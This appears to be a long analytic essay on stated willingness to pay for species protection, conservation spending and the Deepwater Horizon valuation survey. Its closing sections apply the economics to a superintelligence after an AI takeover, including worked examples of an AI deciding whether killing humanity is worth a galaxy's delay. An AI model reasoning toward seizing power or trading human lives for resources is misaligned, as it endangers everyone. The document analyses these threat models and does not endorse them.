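Respondents might also offer what they think a decent household owes to a good cause. When Stevens, More and Glass asked people about their offers for wildlife, about 40 per cent spoke of doing their fair share. If a fair share is an equal share of the cost, and the nets cost the same however many birds they save, a respondent who wants to pay a fair share should give the same answer to all three versions of the bird questionnaire.

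This makes flat answers reasonable, but a fair share depends on the cost and on what other people pay, so the answers do not measure how much the household values the birds. It also justifies paying the same amount for either programme, but not being indifferent between them. A person who owes $80 to wildlife still has good reason to give it to the programme that saves 200,000 birds instead of the one that saves 2,000. A survey that shows each person only one programme can't show whether they would.

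Researchers do not always accept duty as a reason for voting yes. Lopes and Kipperberg analysed a survey of 1,400 Norwegians about preventing an oil spill in the Lofoten Islands. They excluded about a quarter of the respondents, mostly because they considered all the reasons these people gave for their vote invalid. Invalid reasons included feeling committed to pay because every other household should contribute, distrust of the government, and a general willingness to support good environmental causes. Scope elasticities were lower when Lopes and Kipperberg included these people. Fair-share reasoning may have contributed to this, but the analysis did not isolate its effect.

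The same survey measured disbelief, another possible cause of flat answers. Separate groups considered spills that would foul between 5 and 400 kilometres of coast. All respondents read that the spill was certain to happen within ten years unless the government acted. They did not accept this, and believed it least for the biggest spills. Lopes and Kipperberg used these beliefs to estimate what people would have offered to pay if they had considered every spill equally likely.

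| Size of spill | Average perceived probability | WTP, kroner a year | WTP at equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54% | 1,086 | 1,020 |
| Medium | 43% | 1,418 | 1,225 |
| Large | 33% | 1,639 | 2,015 |
| Very large | 27% | 1,869 | 2,394 |

The correction raises the scope elasticity between the smallest and largest spills from 0.12 to 0.19, by the formula used earlier for the bird study. (Lopes and Kipperberg's formula gives 0.27 and 0.41.) Disbelief therefore explains part of the weak response to spill size. But even after the correction, people would pay only 2.3 times as much to prevent a spill that fouled 80 times as much coast.

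Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that Norwegians regard Lofoten as exceptional, and that any serious spill would spoil it. This resembles the persistence model, with an unspoiled coast in place of a surviving species. It also explains why people would pay a substantial sum to prevent even a small spill, whereas the persistence model cannot explain why they would pay a substantial sum to prevent a small number of duck deaths.

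Better information may also make willingness to pay (WTP) more sensitive to quantity. Chung (2025), in *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, found that high-quality video was as effective as virtual reality at producing scope-sensitive WTP for conserving the Amazon rainforest. If people respond to quantity once they can picture it, those who offer similar amounts for different quantities in a plainer survey may not hold a settled view that quantity is unimportant.

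### Species and individual animals

A consistent indifference to numbers may still be morally wrong. Holists about nature hold that species or ecosystems matter in their own right, beyond the animals in them. Holmes Rolston argued that extinction is worse than the deaths of the last few animals, because it ends a form of life that would have continued to produce new ones. So for a holist, a persistence preference with a small *b* can be a correct response to what is valuable.

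Individualists hold that value or moral claims belong to particular creatures. Peter Singer argues that similar suffering deserves equal consideration whichever animal feels it. Tom Regan held that rights belong to individuals, so belonging to a rare species gives an animal no greater claim. On either view, 200,000 birds dying in oil is much worse than 2,000, even if their species are in no danger of extinction. Individualists therefore object to the small *b*. By the same standard, someone who valued humanity only as a kind would see little difference in value between a few million people, safe from extinction, and eight billion.

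Individualists need not pay in proportion to the number of animals saved. At 4 cents per duck, a household would have to pay $8,000 for 200,000 ducks, and it has other obligations. Some individualists also don't think that claims add up. John Taurek argued in 1977 that saving five strangers is not automatically better than saving one different stranger, since nobody experiences the combined loss. But his argument concerns conflicts between different people. If a larger programme saves the same 2,000 birds and 198,000 others, each of the others gives an individualist a further reason to prefer it.

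Neither theory supports the answers in the bird study. A holist should find $80 too much, because the population was safe without the nets. An individualist may offer $80 for 2,000 birds but should offer more for 200,000, unless $80 is all the household can spare.

### Which flat answers the defence covers

The persistence defence works best when a species will probably die out without help and every programme on offer would make it safe. The Swedish woodpecker and the whale survey, with its 300 and 3,000 whales, may be such cases. The defence does not cover people who would pay as much for 50 whales as for 300, since they would be ignoring most of the difference in the whales' chance of survival. It also does not cover animals that would be safe even without help.

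Even where the defence fits, another explanation is possible. Stated WTP rose almost as weakly in the surveys about road injuries and drinking water, where no species was at stake and each injury or illness presumably mattered. Whatever kept WTP from rising more in those surveys could also do so in surveys about whales.

A survey could distinguish between the two explanations by telling respondents that 300 whales are already secure and asking what they would pay for 2,700 more. The household in the worked example would offer $4.70. Someone whose answer expressed a general attitude to whales would probably offer about $40 again.

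## Real payments, conservation spending and continuing extinction

Surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect a species almost never collect the money. Researchers who have asked for it have usually received much less than respondents said they would pay. Seip and Strand (1992), in *Willingness to pay for environmental goods in Norway*, asked a random sample of Norwegians for the most they would pay to join the country's largest environmental association. They then asked everyone whose answer was at least as high as the membership fee to pay it. Of the 64 people who had said they would pay, six did. After interviewing those who had not paid, Seip and Strand concluded that overstatement in the survey explained a substantial part of the gap, but that other reasons also mattered. Someone may be willing to pay for a better environment without wanting to join an association.

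*An examination of the disparity between hypothetical and actual willingness to pay* (Christie, 2007) compared survey answers about conserving red kites, a bird of prey, with donations to the Welsh Kite Trust. Average stated willingness to pay (WTP) was three times the average donation. But among people who named an amount above zero, stated and real payments were equal, so the error lay in predicting whether they would give at all. If 30 of every 100 survey respondents promise $10, for example, and 10 of every 100 people who receive a real request give $10, the average promise is $3 and the average donation is $1. The real donation for red kites, worth $3.99, was the lowest value in Kaval and Roskruge's review of twenty publications that valued a single species of bird.

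The errors also run mostly in one direction. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* reports a field test in which the same people answered both a hypothetical and a real payment question. Everyone who said no to the hypothetical question also said no to the real one, while many who said yes to the hypothetical question then said no when the payment was real.

### The size of hypothetical bias

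*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled 131 studies that compared stated and real payments for public and private goods. On average, stated payments were about twice the real ones (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). Hu warned that the bias may be even larger, because most of the "real" payments came from experiments in which people may have known they were being watched.

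The degree of overstatement varies widely. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) collected 462 ratios of stated to real WTP from 87 studies. The mean ratio was 2.11 but the median was only 1.41, because a minority of studies found very large overstatements. For public goods, nine-tenths of the ratios were below about 4. Kanya (2019) reviewed 50 papers and found a higher average of 3.2, with a range from 0.7 to 11.8. If the households in the whale survey overstated their WTP by the median ratio of 1.41, their stated $40 corresponds to a real WTP of about $28. At Kanya's average, it corresponds to $12.50.

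Existence value does not seem to cause the exaggeration, because people exaggerate about as much when they say what they would spend on themselves. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones.

For charitable causes, some of the gap arises because people can promise a donation and then leave others to pay. Their WTP then lies between the survey figure, which is too high, and the donation, which is too low. The six payments out of 64 in Seip and Strand's study are therefore better evidence about how much an association can raise than about how much Norwegians care for their environment.

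### What narrows the gap

Researchers have tried three main remedies. In "cheap talk", they tell respondents before the question that people tend to exaggerate in surveys, and ask them not to. In a certainty follow-up, they ask people who voted yes how sure they are, and usually count the doubtful ones as voting no. The third, consequentiality, means making respondents believe that their answers may affect what happens and what they have to pay. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's analysis, cheap talk reduced the bias by 41 per cent, certainty follow-ups by 99 per cent and consequentiality by 95 per cent.

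Researchers decide how sure a respondent must be to count as a yes, and can choose a cut-off that happens to match the real payments, so the 99 per cent is weaker evidence than it appears. Evidence on cheap talk is mixed. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that it works better for public goods and where the bias is larger to begin with. But *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, by Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, examined twelve choice experiments that had tested cheap talk and published their scripts, and only three of them had found it clearly effective. Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis associated choice experiments with less bias, contrary to Boyle's warning that they may exaggerate more than contingent valuation.

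Consequentiality has the best theoretical support, because it is one of the conditions under which a yes/no vote gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Carson, Groves and List tested this in *Consequentiality* by having groups vote on whether every member should get a piece of baseball memorabilia at a set price, while varying the chance that the vote would be binding. The votes were consistent with the theory.

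Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, compared survey answers with the result of a real referendum. They surveyed voters about a conservation programme funded by a local property tax surcharge before a public referendum on it. Most respondents did not know about the referendum. The survey predicted fewer yes votes than the programme received, which is the opposite of the usual bias. The difference disappeared among respondents who thought their answers might influence policy.

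Vossler and Watson did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who trusted the survey may have differed in other ways. Still, their result and the red kite donations suggest that much depends on whether everyone has to pay. People who give little to a charity may willingly vote for a tax. If respondents take a survey about a tax seriously, their answers are probably much closer to the truth than the worst donation studies would suggest. Atozou and colleagues found a mean ratio of 1.42 in studies that used some remedy and 2.52 in those that used none.

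### World spending and estimated need

Governments provide most of the money spent on biodiversity. The OECD estimated that the world spent $78 to $91 billion a year on biodiversity between 2015 and 2017, about 0.1 per cent of world output. Governments spent $67.8 billion a year of this within their own countries. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, puts the total for 2010 at about $52 billion.

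More recent estimates use a wider definition. According to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, the UN Environment Programme found that $220 billion went to "nature-based solutions" in 2023, which include climate protection and farmland restoration as well as wildlife conservation. ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* attributes nearly 90 per cent of the money to public sources. The UN programme estimates that the world needs to spend $571 billion a year by 2030, or 0.5 per cent of output, compared with about 0.2 per cent in 2023. UN Türkiye reports that spending on biodiversity and landscape protection, the most specific part of the total, rose by 11 per cent between 2022 and 2023.

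The best-known estimate of need is higher. A 2020 report, summarised in Altiorem's *Financing nature*, put the cost of halting biodiversity loss by 2030 at $722 to $967 billion a year. The Paulson Institute (2025), which helped write that report, says the gap between need and spending has since grown from $711 billion to $942 billion. BusinessGreen's *BloombergNEF* attributes the widening to investment growing more slowly than prices. The UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* (2025) still uses a gap of $700 billion.

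None of these figures is the cost of preventing extinctions. Nearly half of the $722 to $967 billion is for making farming sustainable, and protected areas account for $149 to $192 billion. In 2012, Donal McCarthy of BirdLife International and his colleagues estimated that just protecting threatened species and the places that matter most to wildlife would cost $76.1 billion a year. In *Conservation Will Cost $76 Billion*, Cossins quotes McCarthy comparing this with the almost half a trillion dollars that consumers spend on soft drinks.

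Most of the $76.1 billion was for managing sites. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that conservationists could lower the extinction risk of every known threatened species by at least one category for $3.4 to $4.8 billion a year, at most about 70 cents for each person then alive. Many of the species would still be threatened, but in a milder category. The team assumed that the costs for birds, which it knew best, were a reasonable guide to the costs for other groups.

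| Purpose | Estimate for | Amount a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on biodiversity | 2015–2017 | $78–91 billion | 0.1% |
| Spending on nature-based solutions | 2023 | $220 billion | 0.2% |
| Need for nature-based solutions | 2030 | $571 billion | 0.5% |
| Need for halting biodiversity loss | 2030 | $722–967 billion | 0.7–1.0% |
| Need for lowering threatened species' risk | 2012 | $3.4–4.8 billion | 0.006% |
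| Flows into activities that harm nature | 2023 | $7.3 trillion | 6–7% |

The last row, from the UN Environment Programme, combines $4.9 trillion in private finance with $2.4 trillion in subsidies. The total is about 33 times the $220 billion for nature-based solutions. It is a crude measure, because it includes whole industries such as energy and utilities, and much of what they do has no effect on any endangered species. Development Asia (2025) gives a narrower figure of $840 billion a year for harmful subsidies. According to the same slides, governments spend more on these subsidies in a month than on conservation in a year. That is true if conservation spending is the OECD's $67.8 billion, but not if it is the public share of the $220 billion.

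### The species that receive money

The United States publishes what its federal and state agencies spend on each species under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which totals about $1.2 billion a year. An Associated Press analysis of the figures for 2020 found that about half went to salmon and steelhead trout on the West Coast. Fish as a whole received 67 per cent, mammals 7 per cent, birds 5 per cent, plants about 2 per cent and insects 0.5 per cent. Agencies spent $100 on the Virginia fringed mountain snail and nothing on more than 200 other listed species.

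Existence value cannot explain the salmon's share, because people catch and eat salmon, Native American tribes have treaty rights to them, and the dams that block their migration are expensive to alter. For other species, appearance seems to matter. Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman's 1996 paper *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* examined how American agencies chose which species to list and how much to spend on each. About half of the money spent from 1989 to 1991 went to ten species, including the bald eagle, the northern spotted owl and the Florida panther. Larger animals received more money. Other things equal, species in greater danger received less, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the act.

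Metrick and Weitzman had no direct measure of charisma and used body length instead, so their result does not separate affection for large animals from the higher cost of protecting them, since a panther needs more land than a snail. The negative effect of danger on spending may have arisen because agencies had little idea how to help the rarest species. But surveys show the same preference for familiar animals, and officials who follow public taste would produce roughly this spending pattern.

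Spending is just as uneven internationally. Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many* summarises a 2025 study of nearly 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years. Fewer than 6 per cent of the species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes as threatened had received any targeted support. Forty-seven species received nearly 40 per cent of the money for single-species projects. Amphibians make up about a quarter of threatened vertebrates but received less than 3 per cent of the funding. Turtles and tortoises received 91 per cent of the funding for reptiles. More than 500 projects concerned charismatic animals such as grey wolves and brown bears, which are not in danger worldwide, although some local populations are.

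These projects cost close to $2 billion in total, or about $80 million a year, which is a tiny part of world spending. National parks and forest reserves also protect many species that are not named in any project. The 6 per cent therefore measures how rarely people pay to save a particular species, and is a weaker measure of how many species get some protection.

### Weitzman's Noah's Ark problem

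An uneven distribution is not necessarily a mistake. In *The Noah's Ark Problem*, published in *Econometrica* in 1998, Weitzman asked how a conservationist with a fixed budget should choose among species. He imagined Noah with too small an ark. Noah cares about how distinctive each species is and about how much people like having it in existence, and he wants the best expected result for the space he has. Weitzman showed that Noah should rank the species by

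*Rᵢ* = (*Dᵢ* + *Uᵢ*) × Δ*Pᵢ* / *Cᵢ*.

*Dᵢ* is the distinctiveness of species *i*, which is low if a close relative is likely to survive. *Uᵢ* is the direct value people place on it, including existence value. Δ*Pᵢ* is how much protection would raise its chance of survival, and *Cᵢ* is what the protection costs. Noah boards the species with the highest score first and continues until the ark is full.

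Suppose a government has $6 million and four candidates, with distinctiveness and direct value measured on the same invented scale.

| Species | Distinctiveness | Direct value | Gain in chance of survival | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 20 | 1 | 60 points | $2m | 6.3 |
| Owl | 5 | 35 | 30 points | $4m | 3.0 |
| Whale | 10 | 60 | 20 points | $10m | 1.4 |
| Snail | 4 | 1 | 50 points | $2m | 1.25 |

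The government should save the moss and the owl and spend nothing on the whale or the snail. People value the whale more than the other three species together, but each dollar spent on it achieves too little. The snail is cheap to save but adds little. Dividing the money equally would be worse. In Weitzman's model, at most one species receives partial protection, and every other species receives full protection or none.

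Economists call spending nothing on something one values a corner solution. Corner solutions are normal when many things compete for a fixed budget, so a lack of spending on a snail does not prove that nobody cares about it, though the snail is no better off if people value it but spend nothing.

Actual spending does not follow the rule closely. The score rises with the gain in survival, so an animal that is already safe should score near zero however much people like it, yet brown bears attract projects. But agencies rarely know how much each dollar improves a species' chance of survival, which they would need to know to apply the rule exactly. The simple ranking also treats each species' survival as independent of the others. If the owl eats voles that live in the moss, saving the owl without the moss may be pointless.

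### Extinctions and recoveries

In October 2025 the IUCN's Red List covered 172,620 species, of which it classed 48,646, or 28 per cent, as threatened with extinction. Biologists have not assessed most known species, and those they have assessed are not a random sample. The Paulson Institute has warned that the world could lose up to half of all species by mid-century, which goes well beyond these figures. The mildest threatened category, "vulnerable", does not imply that a species will disappear within a few decades.

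The same update declared several species extinct, including the Christmas Island shrew, the slender-billed curlew and a cone snail. The curlew bred in Siberia and wintered around the Mediterranean, and the last confirmed sighting was in Morocco in 1995. The IUCN waits until there is no reasonable doubt before declaring a species extinct, so recent declarations often concern animals that died out decades ago, and species disappearing now will take as long to be listed as extinct.

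Some species have recovered. The IUCN moved the green turtle from "endangered" to "least concern" in the same update, after decades of protecting nesting beaches and reducing accidental capture in fishing nets. In 2024 it moved the Iberian lynx from "endangered" to "vulnerable". Spain and Portugal had 62 mature lynxes in 2001 and 648 in 2022, after programmes that restored the lynx's habitat, rebuilt the rabbit populations it feeds on and released captive-bred animals.

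Recoveries like these could be lucky exceptions, so a fairer test is to estimate what would have happened without any conservation. Bolam and colleagues asked experts on the most threatened birds and mammals to do this, and estimated in 2021 that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 extinctions since 1993. Fifteen bird and mammal species had died out or probably died out over the same period, so without conservation the number would have been about three to four times as high. The experts had to imagine what would have happened, but this was not hard for the many species that had survived only in captivity or in a few guarded places.

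The 2025 study of projects, by contrast, found no consistent link between the money a species received and its population trend. Donors may direct more money to species in steeper decline, which would hide a real benefit, so the result does not show that the money was wasted. In 2017, Waldron and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by comparing 109 countries. They estimated that $14.4 billion of conservation spending had reduced biodiversity loss by a median of 29 per cent per country. On balance, conservation spending seems to prevent extinctions, and increasing it would prevent more of them.

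### Law and finance in 2025 and 2026

Budgets leave out the costs that regulation imposes. When the Endangered Species Act stops a landowner from felling an owl's nesting trees, the $1.2 billion does not include the value of the lost timber. A weaker law can therefore reduce what a country gives up for wildlife even if spending stays the same.

In April 2025 the Trump administration proposed to rescind the rule under which "harm" to a listed animal includes destroying the habitat it depends on. The Supreme Court had upheld that rule in 1995. Without it, the Endangered Species Act's ban on harming listed animals would apply mainly to people who kill or injure them directly, although habitat loss is the main threat to many of them. A further proposal in November 2025 would end the automatic protection that the Fish and Wildlife Service gives to newly listed threatened species. Another that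 month would let agencies publish the economic cost of listing a species, though the act still requires them to base the decision on biology alone.

In 2022, governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, with a target of raising at least $200 billion a year from all sources. That total includes at least $20 billion a year in international finance by 2025, which The Nature Conservancy reports is within reach. International flows to developing countries specifically for biodiversity rose from $7.6 billion in 2019 to $16.8 billion in 2023, according to the UK government's dashboard. The next target is $30 billion a year by 2030, but aid budgets are under pressure. COP17, the UN biodiversity conference due to open in Yerevan in October 2026, will review progress.

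### Why spending falls short of stated values

Hypothetical bias is too small to explain the whole difference between what people say species are worth and what their governments spend. Richardson and Loomis's median was $36 a year per household for one species. Across roughly 130 million American households, that is about $4.7 billion a year, almost four times what the country's agencies spend on all listed species together. If people would actually pay only a tenth of what they say, which is about the proportion of Seip and Strand's respondents who paid, a single species would still be worth $470 million a year. The species in those surveys were more popular than most, and including the costs of regulation would raise the spending figure, but neither correction is likely to be large enough to close the gap across well over a thousand listed species.

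Australian figures support a similar conclusion, though the costs are less certain. In the survey of 12 Australian species, 75 per cent of respondents in the choice experiment would pay for a plan to prevent extinction, and support was at least 69 per cent even for a snail, a skink, a small fish and a rat. Pannell Discussions quotes the survey team's conclusion that people were unlikely to pay the stated amounts in real life, but that those amounts were still many times higher than the cost of conserving all of the country's threatened species.

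Whether that is right depends on which cost estimate one uses. If 10 million households each paid the median of $60 a year for one species, they would raise $600 million a year. In 2019, Wintle and colleagues estimated that recovering all of Australia's threatened species would cost about $1.7 billion a year, which the payments for three species would cover. In 2025, Ward and colleagues estimated that preventing the extinction of just 99 priority species would cost $15.6 billion a year for 30 years. That would take the payments for 26 species, and a household asked to pay for 26 at once would probably offer less for each. At the time of the earlier estimate, Australian governments were spending about $122 million a year on targeted recovery, far less than either estimated cost.

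Free riding, or leaving others to pay, explains why donations are low but not why public spending is low, because taxes are compulsory. Voters in the referendum that Vossler and Watson studied also supported the tax more strongly than the survey had predicted.

The remaining explanation is politics. Few voters choose a candidate because of one species, and governments almost never ask them about species one at a time. A logging company or group of ranchers that would lose from protecting a species has far more at stake than a household that would pay $10 to save it, and is more likely to organise. Many threatened species also live in poorer countries than most of the people willing to pay for them, so the money has to pass through foreign aid. This explanation fits the persistence of harmful subsidies, but the evidence for it is indirect. A low conservation budget could also mean that voters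 rank wildlife below hospitals and schools.

Most of the damage may also be an unintended result of ordinary production and consumption, rather than of low spending on conservation. Farmers clear forest to grow crops, fishing crews catch turtles in nets meant for shrimp, and consumers buy the products without learning of the harm. A household could sincerely pay $40 a year to protect whales and spend thousands on goods that arrive on ships crossing the whales' feeding grounds. The OECD's *Mobilising finance for biodiversity* argues that subsidies, weak regulation and low prices for what ecosystems provide often make it cheaper to degrade nature than to conserve it. Conservation budgets then pay to repair damage that subsidies encourage. The Paulson Institute estimates that reforming harmful subsidies to farming, fishing and forestry could close half of the financing gap. Recipients would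 have to give up those subsidies, but the reform would not depend on people caring more about wildlife.

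## Many small values compared with one powerful agent's weak preference

Saving a species can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars even if each household would pay only a few dozen, because all the households benefit from the same surviving animals. If 10 million households would each pay $40 to save the whales, for example, saving them is worth $400 million. A loaf of bread, by contrast, feeds only the people who eat it, so it is worth baking only if some buyer values it at more than its cost.

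The economist Paul Samuelson stated the general rule in 1954. An efficient society provides more of a public good until

WTP₁ + WTP₂ + … + WTPₙ = marginal cost,

where WTPᵢ is what person *i* would pay for a little more of the good, and marginal cost is what that little more costs. A superintelligence that made the decision alone would have only one term on the left.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

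In 2010, after an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, BP's Macondo well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) describes a survey of what Americans, including people unlikely ever to visit the Gulf, would pay to prevent another such spill. Richard Bishop and 19 co-authors published an overview of the survey in *Science* in 2017.

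Their interviewers questioned 3,656 adults face to face. They told respondents that another spill would happen within 15 years, described a programme that would prevent the damage, and asked whether they would vote for it if it cost their household a one-off tax. The amount of the tax was chosen at random. Some respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

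| One-off tax | Voting yes, smaller set of injuries | Voting yes, larger set of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Bishop and his co-authors assigned people the lowest values consistent with these votes. Mean willingness to pay was $136 for the smaller set of injuries and $153 for the larger one. Across 112.6 million households, that comes to $15.3 billion and $17.2 billion respectively.

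The survey passed its scope test because support was higher for the larger set at every tax level. But the mean rose by a modest 12.5 per cent, and the $17 difference is only about 1.8 times its standard error, calculated from the published standard errors. The median, estimated by linear interpolation between the votes at $15 and $65, rose much more, from about $28 to about $58.

A minority of respondents account for most of the total. The 28 per cent who accepted a tax of $435 contribute about $122 of the $153 mean, while 42 per cent would not pay $15. As in the red knot survey, the mean would probably have been higher if the researchers had asked about higher taxes. Hypothetical bias raises the estimate, but if respondents overstated their WTP by a factor of 3.2, the average in Kanya's review, the total would still be $5.4 billion.

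BP and the authorities settled in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The details of the negotiations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the survey affected the result.

### Whose values count, and who pays

The total depends heavily on which households an analyst includes. The survey represented households in the 48 contiguous states with at least one English-speaking adult. It left out Mexicans and Cubans, who share the Gulf, and everyone not yet born. If a court had counted only the Gulf states, which have roughly a fifth of American households, the same average would have given a total of about $3.4 billion. The method also records a value of zero for anyone who refused the lowest tax, including people who would have paid to stop the programme.

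A total for a whole population also depends partly on the value assumed for people who did not respond. About half of the eligible households did not take part. If they all placed no value on the programme, the total would be about $8 billion, though that is an extreme assumption.

Even when households' total willingness to pay is well above a programme's cost, voluntary payments may not cover it. Suppose the programme costs $10 billion, or $89 per household. An average household values the whole programme at $153, but its own $89 would buy less than a hundred-millionth of it, which is worth a tiny fraction of a cent to that household. It would also benefit from the protection others paid for, whether or not it contributed. Unless it values the act of giving, it is better off paying nothing.

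A tax prevents free riding, but voters may reject it. At $89 per household, only about 45 per cent of respondents would vote yes, so the programme would lose a referendum even though its total value exceeds its cost by $7 billion. The government could charge people in proportion to their willingness to pay, but that would give them a reason to understate it.

### One agent in place of millions

A single powerful agent would have no free-riding problem, because it would supply all the resources for preserving humans and get everything it wanted from doing so. It would not need to win a referendum or overcome lobbying by loggers and ranchers, since only its own other wants would compete with preservation. In these respects, one agent with a weak preference might act on it more reliably than a human society does.

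But it would also lose the two features that made the Gulf programme worth $17.2 billion, which were the many households whose values were added together and the minority who cared strongly. Suppose one household owned everything that the 112.6 million households own, and its willingness to pay rose from $153 in line with the income elasticities found in surveys.

| Income elasticity of WTP | Offer from the single household |
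|---|---|
| 0.38 | $176,000 |
| 0.59 | $8.6 million |
| 0.77 | $242 million |
| 1 | $17.2 billion |

The resources are the same in every row, but the single owner offers as much as the many households combined only if the elasticity is 1. At any lower elasticity, concentrating wealth reduces the amount offered for a public good. These sums are extrapolated from surveys to incomes far above any surveyed, so only the direction of the effect deserves much weight.

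The averages also do not show a difference in risk. If one survey respondent, picked at random, decided for everyone, there would be a 42 per cent chance that this person would not pay even $15 at their existing income.

A contributor quoted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* suggests that humans would collectively allocate much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents. World spending on biodiversity, at about 0.1 per cent of output, is a thousand times that fraction, although much of it protects things that people use. However, the collective share includes contributions from people who care a great deal, so it does not show what a typical person would give if that person owned everything.

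### Three kinds of preference

Whether a weak preference is enough depends on what else the agent wants. Suppose it has resources *R*, and preserving humans costs *c*, which is one billionth of *R*. Let *f*(*x*) be the value it gets from spending *x* on its other wants, and *w* the weight it places on preserving humans. It preserves them if

*w* > *f*(*R*) − *f*(*R* − *c*).

Because *c* is small, the right-hand side is approximately *λc*, where *λ* is the value of the last unit of resources the agent spends on other things. If *w*/*c* is below *λ*, the agent reaches a corner solution and spends nothing on humans, even though it would rather have them than not.

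With linear utility, *f*(*x*) = *x*, each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the one before. The agent preserves humans only if it values them more than whatever else it could do with *c*. If *c* is a galaxy, the agent must value humans more than a galaxy.

With logarithmic utility, *f*(*x*) = ln *x*, each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, about 0.69. Giving up *c* reduces the agent's utility by −ln(1 − *c*/*R*), which is almost exactly *c*/*R*, so a weight of about one billionth is enough to justify giving it up.

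An agent may also have wants that it can fully satisfy. If its other wants need at most half of *R*, it loses nothing by giving up *c*, and almost any positive weight *w* is enough. But it might keep spare resources as insurance against accidents or rivals, and then *w* must exceed the small value of that insurance.

The table sets *R* at a billion units and *c* at one unit, and then shows what happens when the agent gets richer.

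| Value of other resources | Weight needed | If *R* rises tenfold and *c* stays fixed | If *R* and *c* both rise tenfold | Income elasticity of WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Other wants already satisfied | Just above 0 | Just above 0 | Just above 0 | Above 1 |

The weights in different rows use different scales, so the 1 in the first row does not represent a billion times as much caring as the 10⁻⁹ in the second. Only the way the weight changes with wealth can be compared across rows. The last column can also be compared with the surveys, where most estimates of people's income elasticity lie between 0 and 1, so people behave like neither the linear agent nor the logarithmic one.

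### A fixed cost and a cost that grows with resources

If sparing humans takes a fixed amount of resources, growth helps them in the logarithmic case and does no harm in the linear one. If it takes a fixed share of everything the agent could have, growth harms them in the linear case and makes no difference in the logarithmic one.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI that has seized effectively all power and is expanding its industry into space. He estimates in the comments that letting humans keep a whole star in the long run would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources, and this amount is nearly fixed.

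The larger loss comes from delay, because the AI would have to pause while it moved people into shelters, or avoid boiling the oceans. Greenblatt expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and estimates the loss at well under one billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. One commenter replied that even a short delay would put a great many galaxies permanently out of reach. Delay holds back the whole expansion, so the absolute loss grows with the amount the AI could gain.

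The estimate also assumes a patient AI. An AI that discounted the future at 5 per cent a year would lose about 0.4 per cent of the value of its plans by waiting a month, which is around four million times the billionth in the example. Greenblatt recognises that small motivations would not be enough in such a case.

In his post, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads, meaning computer emulations of their brains, would take closer to one trillionth of an AI's resources. In the comments he says that rounding people up and scanning them would cause a delay comparable to sheltering them, which makes the advantage of uploads seem much smaller. Preserving the Earth itself would take more resources than shelters, though he still expects less than one billionth. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people would have far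 more to protect, and might decide that the whole project required too many resources.

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood Research's own site gave a numerical example. The AI assigns −1 to each living human killed and +1,000 to each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing 8 billion people is then as bad as losing 8 million stars, so the AI would give up the solar system to avoid it. But a galaxy of 100 billion stars is worth 12,500 times as much to this AI as everyone's lives. If the delay meant losing one galaxy, it would let everyone die.

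### Extending the budget share

The formula for budget shares shows how much a human pattern of preferences might shrink with wealth. With a constant income elasticity *e*, multiplying income by *g* multiplies the share offered by *g*ᵉ⁻¹. Suppose a household offers 0.05 per cent of its income for a species, near the bottom of the range in the pooled surveys, and *e* is 0.38. Its share falls to one billionth when

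0.0005 × *g*⁻⁰·⁶² = 10⁻⁹,

which gives *g* of about 1.6 billion. A household that began with an income of $50,000 would by then have about $78 trillion a year, not far short of the income of the whole world. It would offer about $78,000 for the species, up from $25.

The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.59, income would have to grow by a factor of about 79 trillion before the share fell to one billionth. At 0.77, the factor would be about 6 × 10²⁴, and at 1 the share would never fall.

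No survey has tested anything close to this, and the 0.38 comes from regressions without control variables. People may answer a question about whales differently from one about the survival of beings who can ask to be spared. Most importantly, a superintelligence might not share the human wants that compete for a household's money, so the calculation shows only that a human-like preference could become too weak at great wealth, not that an AI's preference would.

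### The exchange about peaches and apples

In the comments under Greenblatt's post, people dispute which kind of preference a superintelligence would have. Greenblatt argues that preserving humans would take so few resources that even an extremely small motivation could suffice. A commenter called it a fallacy to infer a slight share of resources from "slight caring". Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and has no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Even with some taste for variety, they might buy only their five favourite fruits and no apples.

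In the same way, a billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and the AI could prefer to use that galaxy for something else. The commenter thought Greenblatt had tacitly assumed that the AI's other wants had strongly diminishing returns, and argued that small motivations are not enough by default.

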